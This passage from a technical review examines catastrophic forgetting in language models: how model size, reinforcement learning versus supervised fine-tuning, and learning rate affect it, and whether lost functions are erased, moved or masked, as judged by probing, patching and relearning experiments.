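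Han, Song and Park (2026) identified a kind of damage that has little to do with capacity in *A Deafening Silence*. A language model has a separate set of output weights for each token. During training on Korean, most English tokens are never the correct next token, so every step makes them slightly less likely. The gradients are tiny, but they always point in the same direction, and the widely used optimiser Adam rescales them into full-sized steps.

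In five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients prevented 31–51% of the forgetting. A change to Adam that slows updates to these weights prevented 60% of the forgetting in a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 65% in one with 12 billion. The larger models evidently had the same problem, even though each token already had its own output weights.

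### Do larger models forget less in practice?

Several studies find that they do. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text. The rise in the pretraining loss closely followed

A D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of fine-tuning data, and p is the share of pretraining text in the fine-tuning mixture. The other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. For code, α is 0.61, so making the model ten times as large divides the first term by about four.

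Mixing in pretraining text is much more efficient than enlarging the model. For code, B is 1,512, so making 1% of the mixture pretraining text has the same effect in the formula as making the model 16 times as large. The same 1% is equivalent to a model about 4 times as large for legal text and 92 times as large for mathematics problems.

Han and colleagues show how comparisons between model sizes can mislead. They trained Pythia models on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured how much their loss rose on English and code.

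| Parameters | Korean tokens per parameter | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.099 | 0.66 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.028 | 0.47 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.0058 | 0.11 |
| 12 billion | 0.0034 | 0.10 |

The largest models received far less new text relative to their size. In longer runs, forgetting rose from 0.24 at 40 million tokens to 0.31 at 160 million in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and from 0.04 to 0.08 in the largest model. Han and colleagues therefore describe forgetting at scale as deferred rather than absent. Size may still help, since at 160 million tokens the 6.9-billion-parameter model had forgotten less than the 1.4-billion-parameter model in the table, despite having received nearly as much Korean per parameter. But the larger model also trained at a lower learning rate, which reduces forgetting.

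The amount of pretraining matters too. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that after instruction tuning, OLMo-1B did over 2% worse on several benchmarks if it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion. In small models, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights also did more damage after longer pretraining. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such drop in benchmark scores with up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is far fewer tokens per parameter than OLMo-1B had.

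Other studies find no benefit from size. In *CapTrack* (2026), Thede, Winzeck and colleagues trained seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data and saw no consistent relation between size and forgetting. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a general knowledge test but 16.4% lower on multilingual tests. In *RL's Razor* (2025), larger models started with better general abilities, but supervised fine-tuning on science questions led to the same trade-off between new and old tasks at every size.

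*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models forgot somewhat less after instruction tuning or further pretraining on code or mathematics. After heavy reasoning training of models that already followed instructions, no single factor explained the differences in forgetting.

*The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) describes an earlier study that found the opposite pattern, with forgetting growing worse as language models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters. One possible reason is that better models start with higher scores, which can drop further. With Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing, a score of 30% on four-choice questions becomes only about 7%, while a score of 70% becomes 60%.

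How much a network's internal features change during training may also explain some of the disagreement. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, trained image networks of different widths on a sequence of tasks, using two ways of scaling the weights and learning rate. Under one, wider networks change their features less, and they forgot less. Under the other, features change by about the same amount at any width, and extra width did not reduce forgetting. Longer training also changes features more, which may be why an earlier study found that wider networks lost their advantage when trained for longer.

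Almost all these studies measure average loss or benchmark scores, which can hide the disappearance of a rare function. Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data might likewise keep average loss low without preserving the function. If a function appears in one in a million pretraining examples and pretraining text makes up 1% of the mixture, the function appears in only one in a hundred million examples. Adding examples of that function directly would protect it better.

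## Does reinforcement learning disturb existing functions less than supervised fine-tuning?

In most direct comparisons, models trained with RL kept more of their earlier abilities than models trained with SFT to a similar level on the new task. The main reason seems to be that RL trains the model on its own answers, so it can improve without changing much. RL can still cause losses, such as the 8.8-point drop in mathematics during sequential RL. In one well-controlled experiment, the learning rate mattered far more than whether the model trained on its own answers.

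### Older remedies need to know what to protect

McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, calling it catastrophic interference. They trained a small network on one set of addition facts and then on another, and it lost the first set.

In 2017, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation. While the network trains on a new task B, it minimises

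loss B + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Fisher information Fᵢ measures how sensitive predictions on the old task are to that weight. Weights that hardly affect those predictions can move freely, while the penalty pulls the others back toward their old values.

The penalty estimates the curvature term in the formula for a small update. In the earlier example, loss A was ½(100x² + y²), with its minimum at (0, 0). If F were 100 for x and 1 for y, and λ were 1, the penalty would equal loss A. In a real network the penalty is only an approximation, partly because it treats each weight separately.

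Replay is another old remedy. It mixes examples from the old task into the new training, which restores the old task's gradient. Adding pretraining text to fine-tuning data is a form of replay. The literature review in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a 2019 version for RL that stores past experience in a buffer and also trains the model to imitate its earlier behaviour.

Both remedies need data from the old task, or at least a measurement made on it. Developers of language models can't list every function they want to keep, so a training method that caused less forgetting without needing such a list would be very useful.

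### Four domains, one after another

Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, science, code and logic puzzles, either mixed together or one after another in that order.

| Accuracy, % | Mathematics | Science | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.1 | 34.9 | 15.0 | 31.0 |
| SFT, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
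| SFT, sequential | 78.2 | 31.1 | 14.3 | 9.0 |
| RL, mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 15.7 | 37.0 |
| RL, sequential | 86.6 | 49.3 | 17.3 | 43.0 |

In the reported results, sequential SFT left the model 23.1% below the original on average, while sequential RL left it 24.9% above and mixed SFT 7.4% above. Each figure is an average of the relative changes in four scores. After sequential SFT, logic fell by 71% and the other three scores fell by 5.9%, 10.9% and 4.7%, so logic accounts for about three quarters of the total decline. Without logic, the average loss would be about 7%.

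Logic was also the last stage, so no later training could have overwritten it. SFT on logic alone raised the score from 31 to 35, but SFT on mathematics alone lowered it to 15 and SFT on science alone to 10. It looks as if the earlier stages left the model in a state that the logic stage could not repair, which is as much a failure to learn as it is forgetting. Some of the drop could also come from answers that ran too long or used the wrong format.

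The repeat with a larger, 7-billion-parameter model is more convincing because the damage from SFT did not depend on one test. Sequential SFT lowered the model's scores on all six benchmarks, by 7 to 16.5 points, while sequential RL raised its average score by 7.5 points.

Still, the comparison varied more than the training method. In SFT, the model imitated long worked solutions written by other models, while in RL it practised mostly on different problem sets. The SFT learning rate was also more than three times the RL rate.

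### Does the shared part of the gradient cancel?

Zhu and colleagues used an RL algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each a reward. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

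The advantages in a group always add up to zero. Suppose the model writes two right answers with reward 1 and two wrong answers with reward 0, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Suppose also that moving the weights along (3, 1) makes each right answer more likely, and moving them along (3, −1) makes each wrong answer more likely. The average of the four directions, weighted by the advantages, is (0, 1). The 3 shared by all the answers cancels, leaving only the difference between right and wrong answers. SFT on the two right answers would move the weights along (3, 1), and the 3 could easily conflict with another task.

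Zhu and colleagues argue that this is why RL updates for different tasks interfere so little. They measured weight changes with a length of about 7.4 for SFT and about 0.03 for RL. The cosine similarity between the changes for different tasks was around 0.1 or higher for SFT and about 0.00001 for RL.

The cancellation happens, but it probably explains less than they suggest. When a model samples its own answers, the probability-weighted average of these directions over all possible answers is exactly zero, because the probabilities sum to one. The shared part in a small group is therefore sampling noise. Subtracting the average reward removes that noise but leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged. In SFT, someone else wrote the answers, so the average is not zero. If this reasoning is right, most of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the source of the answers.

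The cosines are also weaker evidence than they look. Two random directions in a model of this size would have a cosine of roughly 0.00003, and Qwen3-4B got worse at mathematics even though the cosines were near zero.

### Do RL updates fade as the model improves?

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, put more weight on the size of the advantages. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the reward is 1 or 0. If each advantage is just the reward minus the average reward, its average size is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 when the model is right half the time, 0.18 at 90% and 0.02 at 99%. The updates therefore shrink as the model approaches 100% accuracy on the question.

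The fading is slower with GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation changes the average size to 2√(p(1 − p)), which makes the three values 1, 0.6 and 0.2. SFT gradients also tend to shrink as a model fits its examples, so the contrast with SFT is weaker than Ren and colleagues describe. Adam's rescaling can also offset some of the fading.

Their measurements of the finished models are more informative. The table shows how far the weights of Llama-3.1-8B moved under three kinds of training. Rejection fine-tuning is SFT on the model's own answers after a program has removed the wrong ones.

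| Length of the weight change | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.50 | 7.75 | 4.83 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 2.36 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
| RL | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Training on the model's own answers reduced the size of the update by a factor of about three, and RL reduced it by about another factor of three. The source of the answers therefore explains only part of the difference in update size.

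Ren and colleagues measured interference by merging pairs of models trained on different tasks. When they averaged the weights, SFT models lost 22% of their performance and RL models lost 17%. With TIES, a merging method that discards small changes and resolves disagreements in sign, SFT models lost 19% and RL models lost 7%. Zhu and colleagues found a wider gap when they added up the weight changes from four tasks. Their merged 1.5-billion-parameter model kept 94% of the single-task performance with RL and 65% with SFT.

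Merging differs from sequential training, though, because the merged models all start from the same weights and no update is adjusted for damage done by another. Merging mainly tests whether changes made separately can be added together.

Ren and colleagues also moved each model's weights either towards the merged model or the same distance in a random direction. Random movement did little harm to either kind of model, while movement towards the merged model harmed the SFT models but not the RL models. This is good evidence that direction matters for SFT, but weaker evidence that RL found harmless directions, because the RL weight changes were roughly eight to eleven times smaller.

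### Staying close to the original answers

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal offer a different explanation in *RL's Razor*. Many models can solve a new task equally well, and RL tends to find one whose answers stay close to the original model's.

Suppose a question has two correct answers. The original model gives the first a probability of 0.5, the second 0.1, and wrong answers 0.4. RL samples from the model and reinforces whatever is correct, so it might end at 5/6 for the first answer and 1/6 for the second. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model is then ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. Suppose instead that an SFT dataset always gives the second answer. A model that learns it perfectly has a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. Both models always answer correctly, but the SFT model is much further from the original.

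Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, RL converges to the correct solution closest to the starting model. One condition is that the set of achievable models is convex. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this, so the proof is a useful guide to how RL affects them but doesn't guarantee the result.

They tested the idea on a small network that had learned to label digits as odd or even and to recognise clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so there were many correct solutions. They then trained the network on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Three measures of weight change, including the Fisher-weighted distance that elastic weight consolidation penalises, explained 34% to 58%. In language models, the KL divergence on the new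 task explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a more direct test in the small network. They worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's original predictions and used them for SFT. The network forgot less than it did with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. At least in this network, then, forgetting depended more on the outputs used for training than on the SFT objective itself.

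In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a weaker relationship. Across two small language models, three tasks and three training methods, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. On one task, one form of SFT moved a Llama model further from its original answers than another did, yet caused less forgetting.

### Which part of RL protects old abilities?

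RL differs from SFT in several ways at once. It trains on the current model's own answers (on-policy data), learns from wrong answers as well as right ones, weights answers by their advantages, and often penalises moving away from the original model. A few experiments changed these factors one at a time.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on science questions. Two used on-policy data and two used fixed data, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Both on-policy methods caused little forgetting, less than either fixed-data method. Learning from wrong answers made little difference to forgetting. However, Ren and colleagues found that RL models merged better when training included wrong answers, so wrong answers may help when adding separate updates together.

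Chen and colleagues tested the effect of GRPO's advantage estimates by comparing it with REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm, which they ran with the raw reward instead. They trained each model on one task and measured the average drop in performance on the others, including safety tests. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Average drop on other tasks, points | Instruction following | General knowledge | Arithmetic |
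|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 27.8 | 38.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | 7.7 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 3.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 5.6 | 14.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE | 2.9 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

REINFORCE often learned less than GRPO, and a model that learns little may also forget little. But this can't explain the arithmetic result for Qwen, where REINFORCE raised the score by 11.9 points and SFT by 10.4, yet only SFT damaged the other abilities. That result is evidence against the claim that normalised advantages are responsible for preserving those abilities. It is also evidence against a related idea, which *TSRL* (2026) attributes to Lai and colleagues, that the variance of the rewards scales the updates and so protects sensitive weights. Removing the penalty for moving away from the original model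 also usually made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following.

The most useful comparison keeps the SFT objective and varies only how recently the model generated its training answers. Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting when they trained models on correct answers from the original model. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar contrast in models learning to write shorter solutions. Accuracy held up with newly generated answers but fell substantially with a fixed set.

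The KL explanation does not easily account for why SFT on the original model's own answers failed to protect existing functions. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that keeping only a model's correct answers gives the correct distribution closest to the model's own, so SFT on those answers should have disturbed little. The mismatch is probably because Chen and colleagues drew only five answers per question. Repeated training on such a small sample can make the model memorise those answers instead of matching the distribution they came from. Drawing fresh answers during training prevents this because the sample keeps changing.

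In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the on-policy objective began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour lay far from anything the model already did. When the model could represent only one kind of behaviour at a time, the SFT objective caused slightly less forgetting than the on-policy objective.

### Or is it the learning rate?

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, 2026) ran the best-controlled test of on-policy data and found that it made almost no difference. They trained a small Llama model to match the word-by-word probabilities of a larger one, using text generated by either the small model (on-policy) or the large one (off-policy) and keeping everything else in training the same. They also varied the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence used to compare the two models. The forward direction penalises the small model for assigning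 low probability to words that the large model rates as likely, and the reverse direction penalises it for assigning high probability to words that the large model rates as unlikely.

At a learning rate of 0.00001, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of which model had written the training text. In a wider sweep on an arithmetic task, off-policy training caused slightly less forgetting than on-policy training in nearly every matched comparison. With the forward KL divergence, the lower learning rate did not reduce accuracy on the new tasks, which was 71–73% in every condition.

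Differences in learning rate make many comparisons between SFT and RL harder to interpret, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, in which SFT had the higher learning rate. But they don't explain all the results that favour RL. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between new-task performance and forgetting, and RL still did better. When Chen and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for SFT on the original model's answers, the model forgot less but never reached the same score on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data.

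The two sets of results may be compatible, because Piskorz and colleagues trained the small model to match the large model's probabilities in both conditions, regardless of who wrote the text. In a comparison of SFT with RL, the target also differs, since SFT trains the model towards another writer's solutions while RL strengthens solutions it already had. On this reading, on-policy data protects old functions mostly by setting a target closer to the model's existing behaviour, and a low learning rate protects them by limiting unnecessary changes as the model approaches its target. The low learning rate may also have been sufficient because the small model was trained on all of the large model's probabilities instead of single sampled answers.

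The learning rate can account for another supposed advantage of RL, that it leaves most weights unchanged. In the experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, 85–90% of weights barely moved at the lower rate and 52–60% at the higher one. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the effect in their own models to rounding, because the number format they used could not store very small changes. A more precise format gave the same performance and left almost no weights unchanged.

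### Does RL keep more of the circuit?

All these experiments measured forgetting with test scores. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for it in the attention heads of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Before and after training the model on science questions, they used learned binary masks to find the heads responsible for its answers to chemistry questions.

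| Circuit after training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 265 | 296 |
| Share of the original circuit's heads kept | 52% | 68% |
| Share expected by chance | 46% | 51% |

The original circuit had 297 of the model's 576 heads, about half, so the overlap expected by chance is high. The actual overlap exceeded chance by 17 percentage points after RL but only 6 after SFT. The RL circuit's larger size explains less than half of the gap between the 68% overlap after RL and the 52% after SFT.

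The cause of the gap is less clear. Rojas Nunez and colleagues produced the RL model by continuing to train the SFT model, so the two methods did not start from the same model. Taken literally, the result means that RL brought back heads that SFT had removed from the circuit. Yet their graph of retention during training shows both methods starting at 100%. The comparison also needs a baseline from repeating the search on the unchanged model. If two such searches agreed on only 70% of the heads, RL would have changed almost nothing that the search could detect.

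The circuit is also the wrong one for measuring forgetting, because the model uses it to answer chemistry questions. The training was meant to improve those answers, among other things, so a change in the circuit could be a sign of learning. To show that RL protects old functions, researchers would have to find the circuit for an old function, such as subject-verb agreement, and test it after training.

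Rojas Nunez and colleagues report that the RL model kept more heads and more of its earlier abilities, even though its outputs had diverged further from the original model's. They measured this divergence on the old tasks, so their result does not necessarily contradict *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld and colleagues relate forgetting to divergence on the new task. One model is too little evidence to conclude that changes in circuits predict forgetting better than changes in outputs.

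### What changes in the features?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, avoided the problem of unequal starting points by training each of two Qwen base models separately with SFT and with RL on the same mathematics dataset. They compared the resulting models with a sparse crosscoder, which describes the internal signals of several models using one common list of features. Each feature has a separate set of output weights for each model. Two models share a feature if its weights are equally large in both, while a feature with weights near zero in one model belongs to the other.

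Most features were shared with the base model after both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). SFT quickly added many specialised features, while RL made smaller changes that continued throughout training. This fits the idea that RL stays closer to the original model, but SFT also left most of the features in place.

The loss of ability under SFT was just as uneven. In Qwen2.5-7B, SFT lowered the score on a commonsense test from 77.6 to 30.1, while RL lowered it only to 76.1. On four other general tests, SFT lowered the score by 2 to 7.5 points. Most features remained intact, so the 47.5-point drop could mean that a few important features changed, or that the model stopped using features it still had. Shi and colleagues found that switching off the features behind RL's gains lowered the RL model's scores, and that strengthening them in the base model raised its scores.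 They did not run the corresponding test on the commonsense ability that SFT had damaged.

RL can also change how strongly a network uses its existing connections. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared models of about seven billion parameters before and after RL on mathematics. After RL, the estimated importance of connections between components mostly rose and was spread over more connections, even on problems that both versions solved. A model trained on fixed pairs of better and worse answers showed no consistent rise. These changes may well be harmless, but they mean that circuits can work differently even after a small change in the weights.

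## Is a function that disappears erased, moved or masked?

The commonsense ability that Qwen2.5-7B lost in Shi and colleagues' experiment may have been erased or only masked. Researchers try to tell which happened by examining, editing and briefly retraining models that have lost a function. In the clearest cases, functions lost suddenly were mostly masked, while those lost slowly were mostly erased. Fast relearning is weaker evidence than it seems that a function survived.

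### What each answer predicts

Suppose a model fails the cabinet sentences after training on code. Researchers can test it in four ways:

- A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read some information from the model's internal signals, such as whether the subject is plural.
- Pruning removes neurons or weights, in this case to see whether the lost function comes back.
- Patching from the old model uses signals saved before the code training, on the same sentence.
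- A relearning test trains the model on the lost function again and counts the steps it needs.

| Test | If masked | If moved | If erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Succeeds | Succeeds, perhaps in other layers | Does no better than in a model that never learned the function |
| Pruning a few neurons | Can restore the function | Has little effect on the old site, does harm at the new one | Does not restore it |
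| Patching from the old model | A small patch restores it | Patching the old site changes little | Restores it only if the patch supplies what is missing |
| Relearning | Much faster than in a control model | Not needed | As slow as in a control model |

A function that has moved still works, so it seems to have disappeared only if someone checks the old component.

Each test can mislead. A probe may read the subject's number from a signal that the rest of the network doesn't use. Patching can make an erased function look masked, because the old model supplies the missing information. In Pythia-1b, for example, patching in the main agreement head's old signal could produce the right verb even if training had destroyed every neuron that detects plurals.

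### A small change on top of an old skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) combined several of these tests in an early study, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They trained small transformers to count how often a letter, usually a, occurs in a string, and then fine-tuned them to count b. In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one. They call a small change like this, built on top of an existing capability, a wrapper.

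Fine-tuning with this shortcut could make the models fail at counting a's. When the learning rate was low, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and damaged the new one. The researchers had searched for neurons whose removal would help the models count a's, but removing 15 neurons could hardly have created that ability. In most of the models, a linear probe could also still read the number of a's.

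They then trained the models to count a again. If b had made up 10% or 30% of the counting examples in pretraining, the models recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. If b had made up only 0.1%, they needed about 3,000. A control model that had learned to count b but not a needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only with the higher of two learning rates. The models therefore needed over three quarters fewer steps than the control when b had made up 10% or 30% of the examples, but only about a third fewer when it had made up 0.1%.

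The higher learning rate, a tenth of the pretraining rate, damaged the old capability more. At that rate, the probes became less accurate when the model had also seen almost no *b* in pretraining. In transformers with a hand-built counting program, attention shifted away from *a* only when the rate was high and the data offered no shortcut based on counting *a*. The old capability survived best when the changes were small or the new task could reuse it.

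Jain and colleagues also took models that wrote short children's stories, fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table shows results for two of the three methods of removing twists, at the higher learning rate.

| Share of stories with a twist | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
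| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Control, pretrained without twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering alone never fully suppressed the twists, so its quick recovery is not surprising. The other two rows make a fairer comparison because they start at the same level. Almost all the percentages in the full results are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories. If so, the gap after 30 steps is only about four stories. The loss is better evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it dropped within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

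### Facts that come back

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found a way to restore access to old knowledge without teaching it again. They trained a language model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about those people, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

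To test whether the model still stored the old facts after training on new people, they retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy on that other half recovered to 96%. The retraining data contained nothing about the people in the test, so the model must already have stored those facts. They call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply its stored knowledge to the task. They also restored a chat model's refusals with ten examples.

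This design works because each fact is separate. Examples of subject-verb agreement would teach the rule itself, so a network could succeed on new sentences by either restoring the old function or learning it again.

Until the retraining, the model got about nine in ten of the old questions wrong, so users could not get most of the old facts from it. Preventing the loss was harder than reversing it. Freezing the lowest layers while the model learned about the new people raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, and replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. Elastic weight consolidation reached only 13%.

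### How a shared shift can hide old knowledge

Palit and colleagues explain how so many facts can become inaccessible so quickly. In their main experiment, one set of old facts had answers from one half of the possible answers, and all the new facts had answers from the other half. Early in training, the new facts all push the model towards the half that contains their answers. The model represents old and new facts in partly the same way because the questions have the same form, so the old facts are pushed towards that half too.

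For example, suppose the right answer to an old question scores 3 points higher than any other answer. If training adds 5 points to every answer in the new half, the right answer loses by 2. It still beats every other answer in its own half, and subtracting the 5 points would restore its lead. But training also makes small changes that differ from one old fact to the next. Once those changes have removed the 3-point lead, subtracting the 5 points no longer restores it.

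In a small transformer, subtracting the average change in the answer scores eliminated the sudden collapse and left only a slow decline. This experiment distinguishes masking from erasure unusually well because both happened in the same model, masking quickly and erasure slowly.

The shift can also reverse without training on any old data. A transformer rescales its internal signals to a standard size, so a large shared shift weakens the signals that distinguish one fact from another. At first this helps with the new facts, because the model's specific predictions about them are wrong. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with recalling them, so further training reduces it and the old facts become accessible again.

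Palit and colleagues tested this in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Its recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered when they trained it on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, but never recovered when they trained it on real products and their manufacturers. They think this is because a product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the shared shift stayed useful.

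They then took the total change in each weight matrix and removed its largest single direction. This restored most of the lost facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing part of an update partly undoes the training, which could bring back even erased facts, and the edit did reduce recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with the same accuracy on the new ones, which undoing the training alone would not explain.

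### When the features themselves fade

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* makes a similar distinction for single features, which it treats as directions in a layer's signals. Later layers read each feature from its direction, so they misread it if that direction changes and they don't adjust. Realigning them can restore the function. If the feature instead loses capacity, meaning that the layer no longer represents it distinctly, later layers cannot recover it.

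The capacity of feature i, with direction and strength φᵢ, is

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all the features in the layer, including i. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. If two features have length 1 and an inner product of 0.6, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.36), or 0.74. If one of them then fades to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.09), or 0.41.

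The study applied this to an image network that learned five pairs of image classes in turn. The researchers built a new output layer for each old pair, aligned with the current directions of its features. If misreading were the only problem, this should have restored the old accuracy. Accuracy recovered only for the first pair, which shared features with the second, and barely improved for the others. The researchers concluded that fading was the main cause of the lost accuracy.

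The failed repair is some evidence of erasure, but the repair itself may have been poor, because its feature directions came from a crosscoder, which only approximates the features a network uses. A stronger check would be to retrain the output layer on half of the old images and test it on the rest.

### Patching between models

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced cross-model activation patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to find out why fine-tuning had improved entity tracking. In this task, the model is given a list such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and has to complete "Box F contains the".

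Researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B and tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, with all other heads ablated. One version had been trained on conversations and two on arithmetic.

| Model | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B (conversations) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
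| Goat-7B (arithmetic) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B (arithmetic) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored almost zero. The heads also kept their roles. Some located the right object's position in the list, others passed that position on, and others fetched the object. But the circuit had grown in the arithmetic models, where searches found 175 heads, including most of the original ones.

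Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B and an arithmetic model on the same text and patched selected heads in Llama-7B, replacing their outputs with the arithmetic model's. Patching the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the arithmetic model's accuracy, so the models evidently still represented the information in compatible ways. But the fetching heads come last in the circuit, so their outputs also reflect improvements at earlier steps. Patching the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially, so the fetching step was probably not the only one to improve.

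Training on arithmetic helped entity tracking, so this experiment shows that fine-tuning can reuse a circuit, but not that the circuit would survive training on an objective that conflicts with it.

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) tested an opposing objective. GPT-2-small, an early language model, normally completes "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with "Rebecca". The researchers trained it to answer "Mark". Before this training, the right name was typically about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. After five passes through the data, the wrong name was roughly 60,000 times as probable as the right one.

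Patching between the models showed that most of the damage was in the original circuit. Heads that had promoted or opposed the right name now did the same to the wrong one. Training on correct sentences returned the heads to their original roles.

These heads do not fit neatly into any of the three categories. The function had not moved, and it was not simply masked, because the heads themselves had reversed what they did. Their recovery doesn't show that the old mechanism had survived, because Chhabra and colleagues did not compare it with the progress of a model that had never learned the task. The intact model also improved a great deal after one pass through the correct sentences.

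### When only part of a circuit moves

The clearest example of a function moving comes from ordinary pretraining. Yao and colleagues tracked subject-verb agreement in ten versions of Pythia-410m and in Pythia-1b. None of the models had the same three leading attention heads at the end of training as at step 2,000, when they had just learned agreement.

The neurons that register the subject's number were more stable than the heads. Of the 21 most important neurons in Pythia-1b at step 18,000, 18 were still among the most important at the end of training. When one head replaced another, many of the circuit's neurons switched to the new head. A researcher looking at the heads could therefore conclude that the function had moved, and one looking at the neurons that it had stayed in place.

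Pretraining rewarded agreement throughout, so these results do not show that moving can protect a function from damage by a rival objective. Restricting which parts of the network can change may not keep a circuit in place. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that circuits shifted more when fine-tuning was limited to components chosen by a circuit search than when it was unrestricted.

### Does fast relearning show that a function survived?

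A model may relearn a function quickly because the mechanism is intact, because some useful pieces remain, or because the function is easy for any similar model to learn. A control model that never had the function can rule out the last explanation if it gets the same training budget and is otherwise as similar as possible. Ding and colleagues' short mathematics refresh had no such control.

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) studies single facts with careful controls. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned some invented facts correctly. For others, it saw the same names and possible answers but never the right pairing, and for a third group it learned a wrong answer. The model then trained on a stream of unrelated new facts before relearning.

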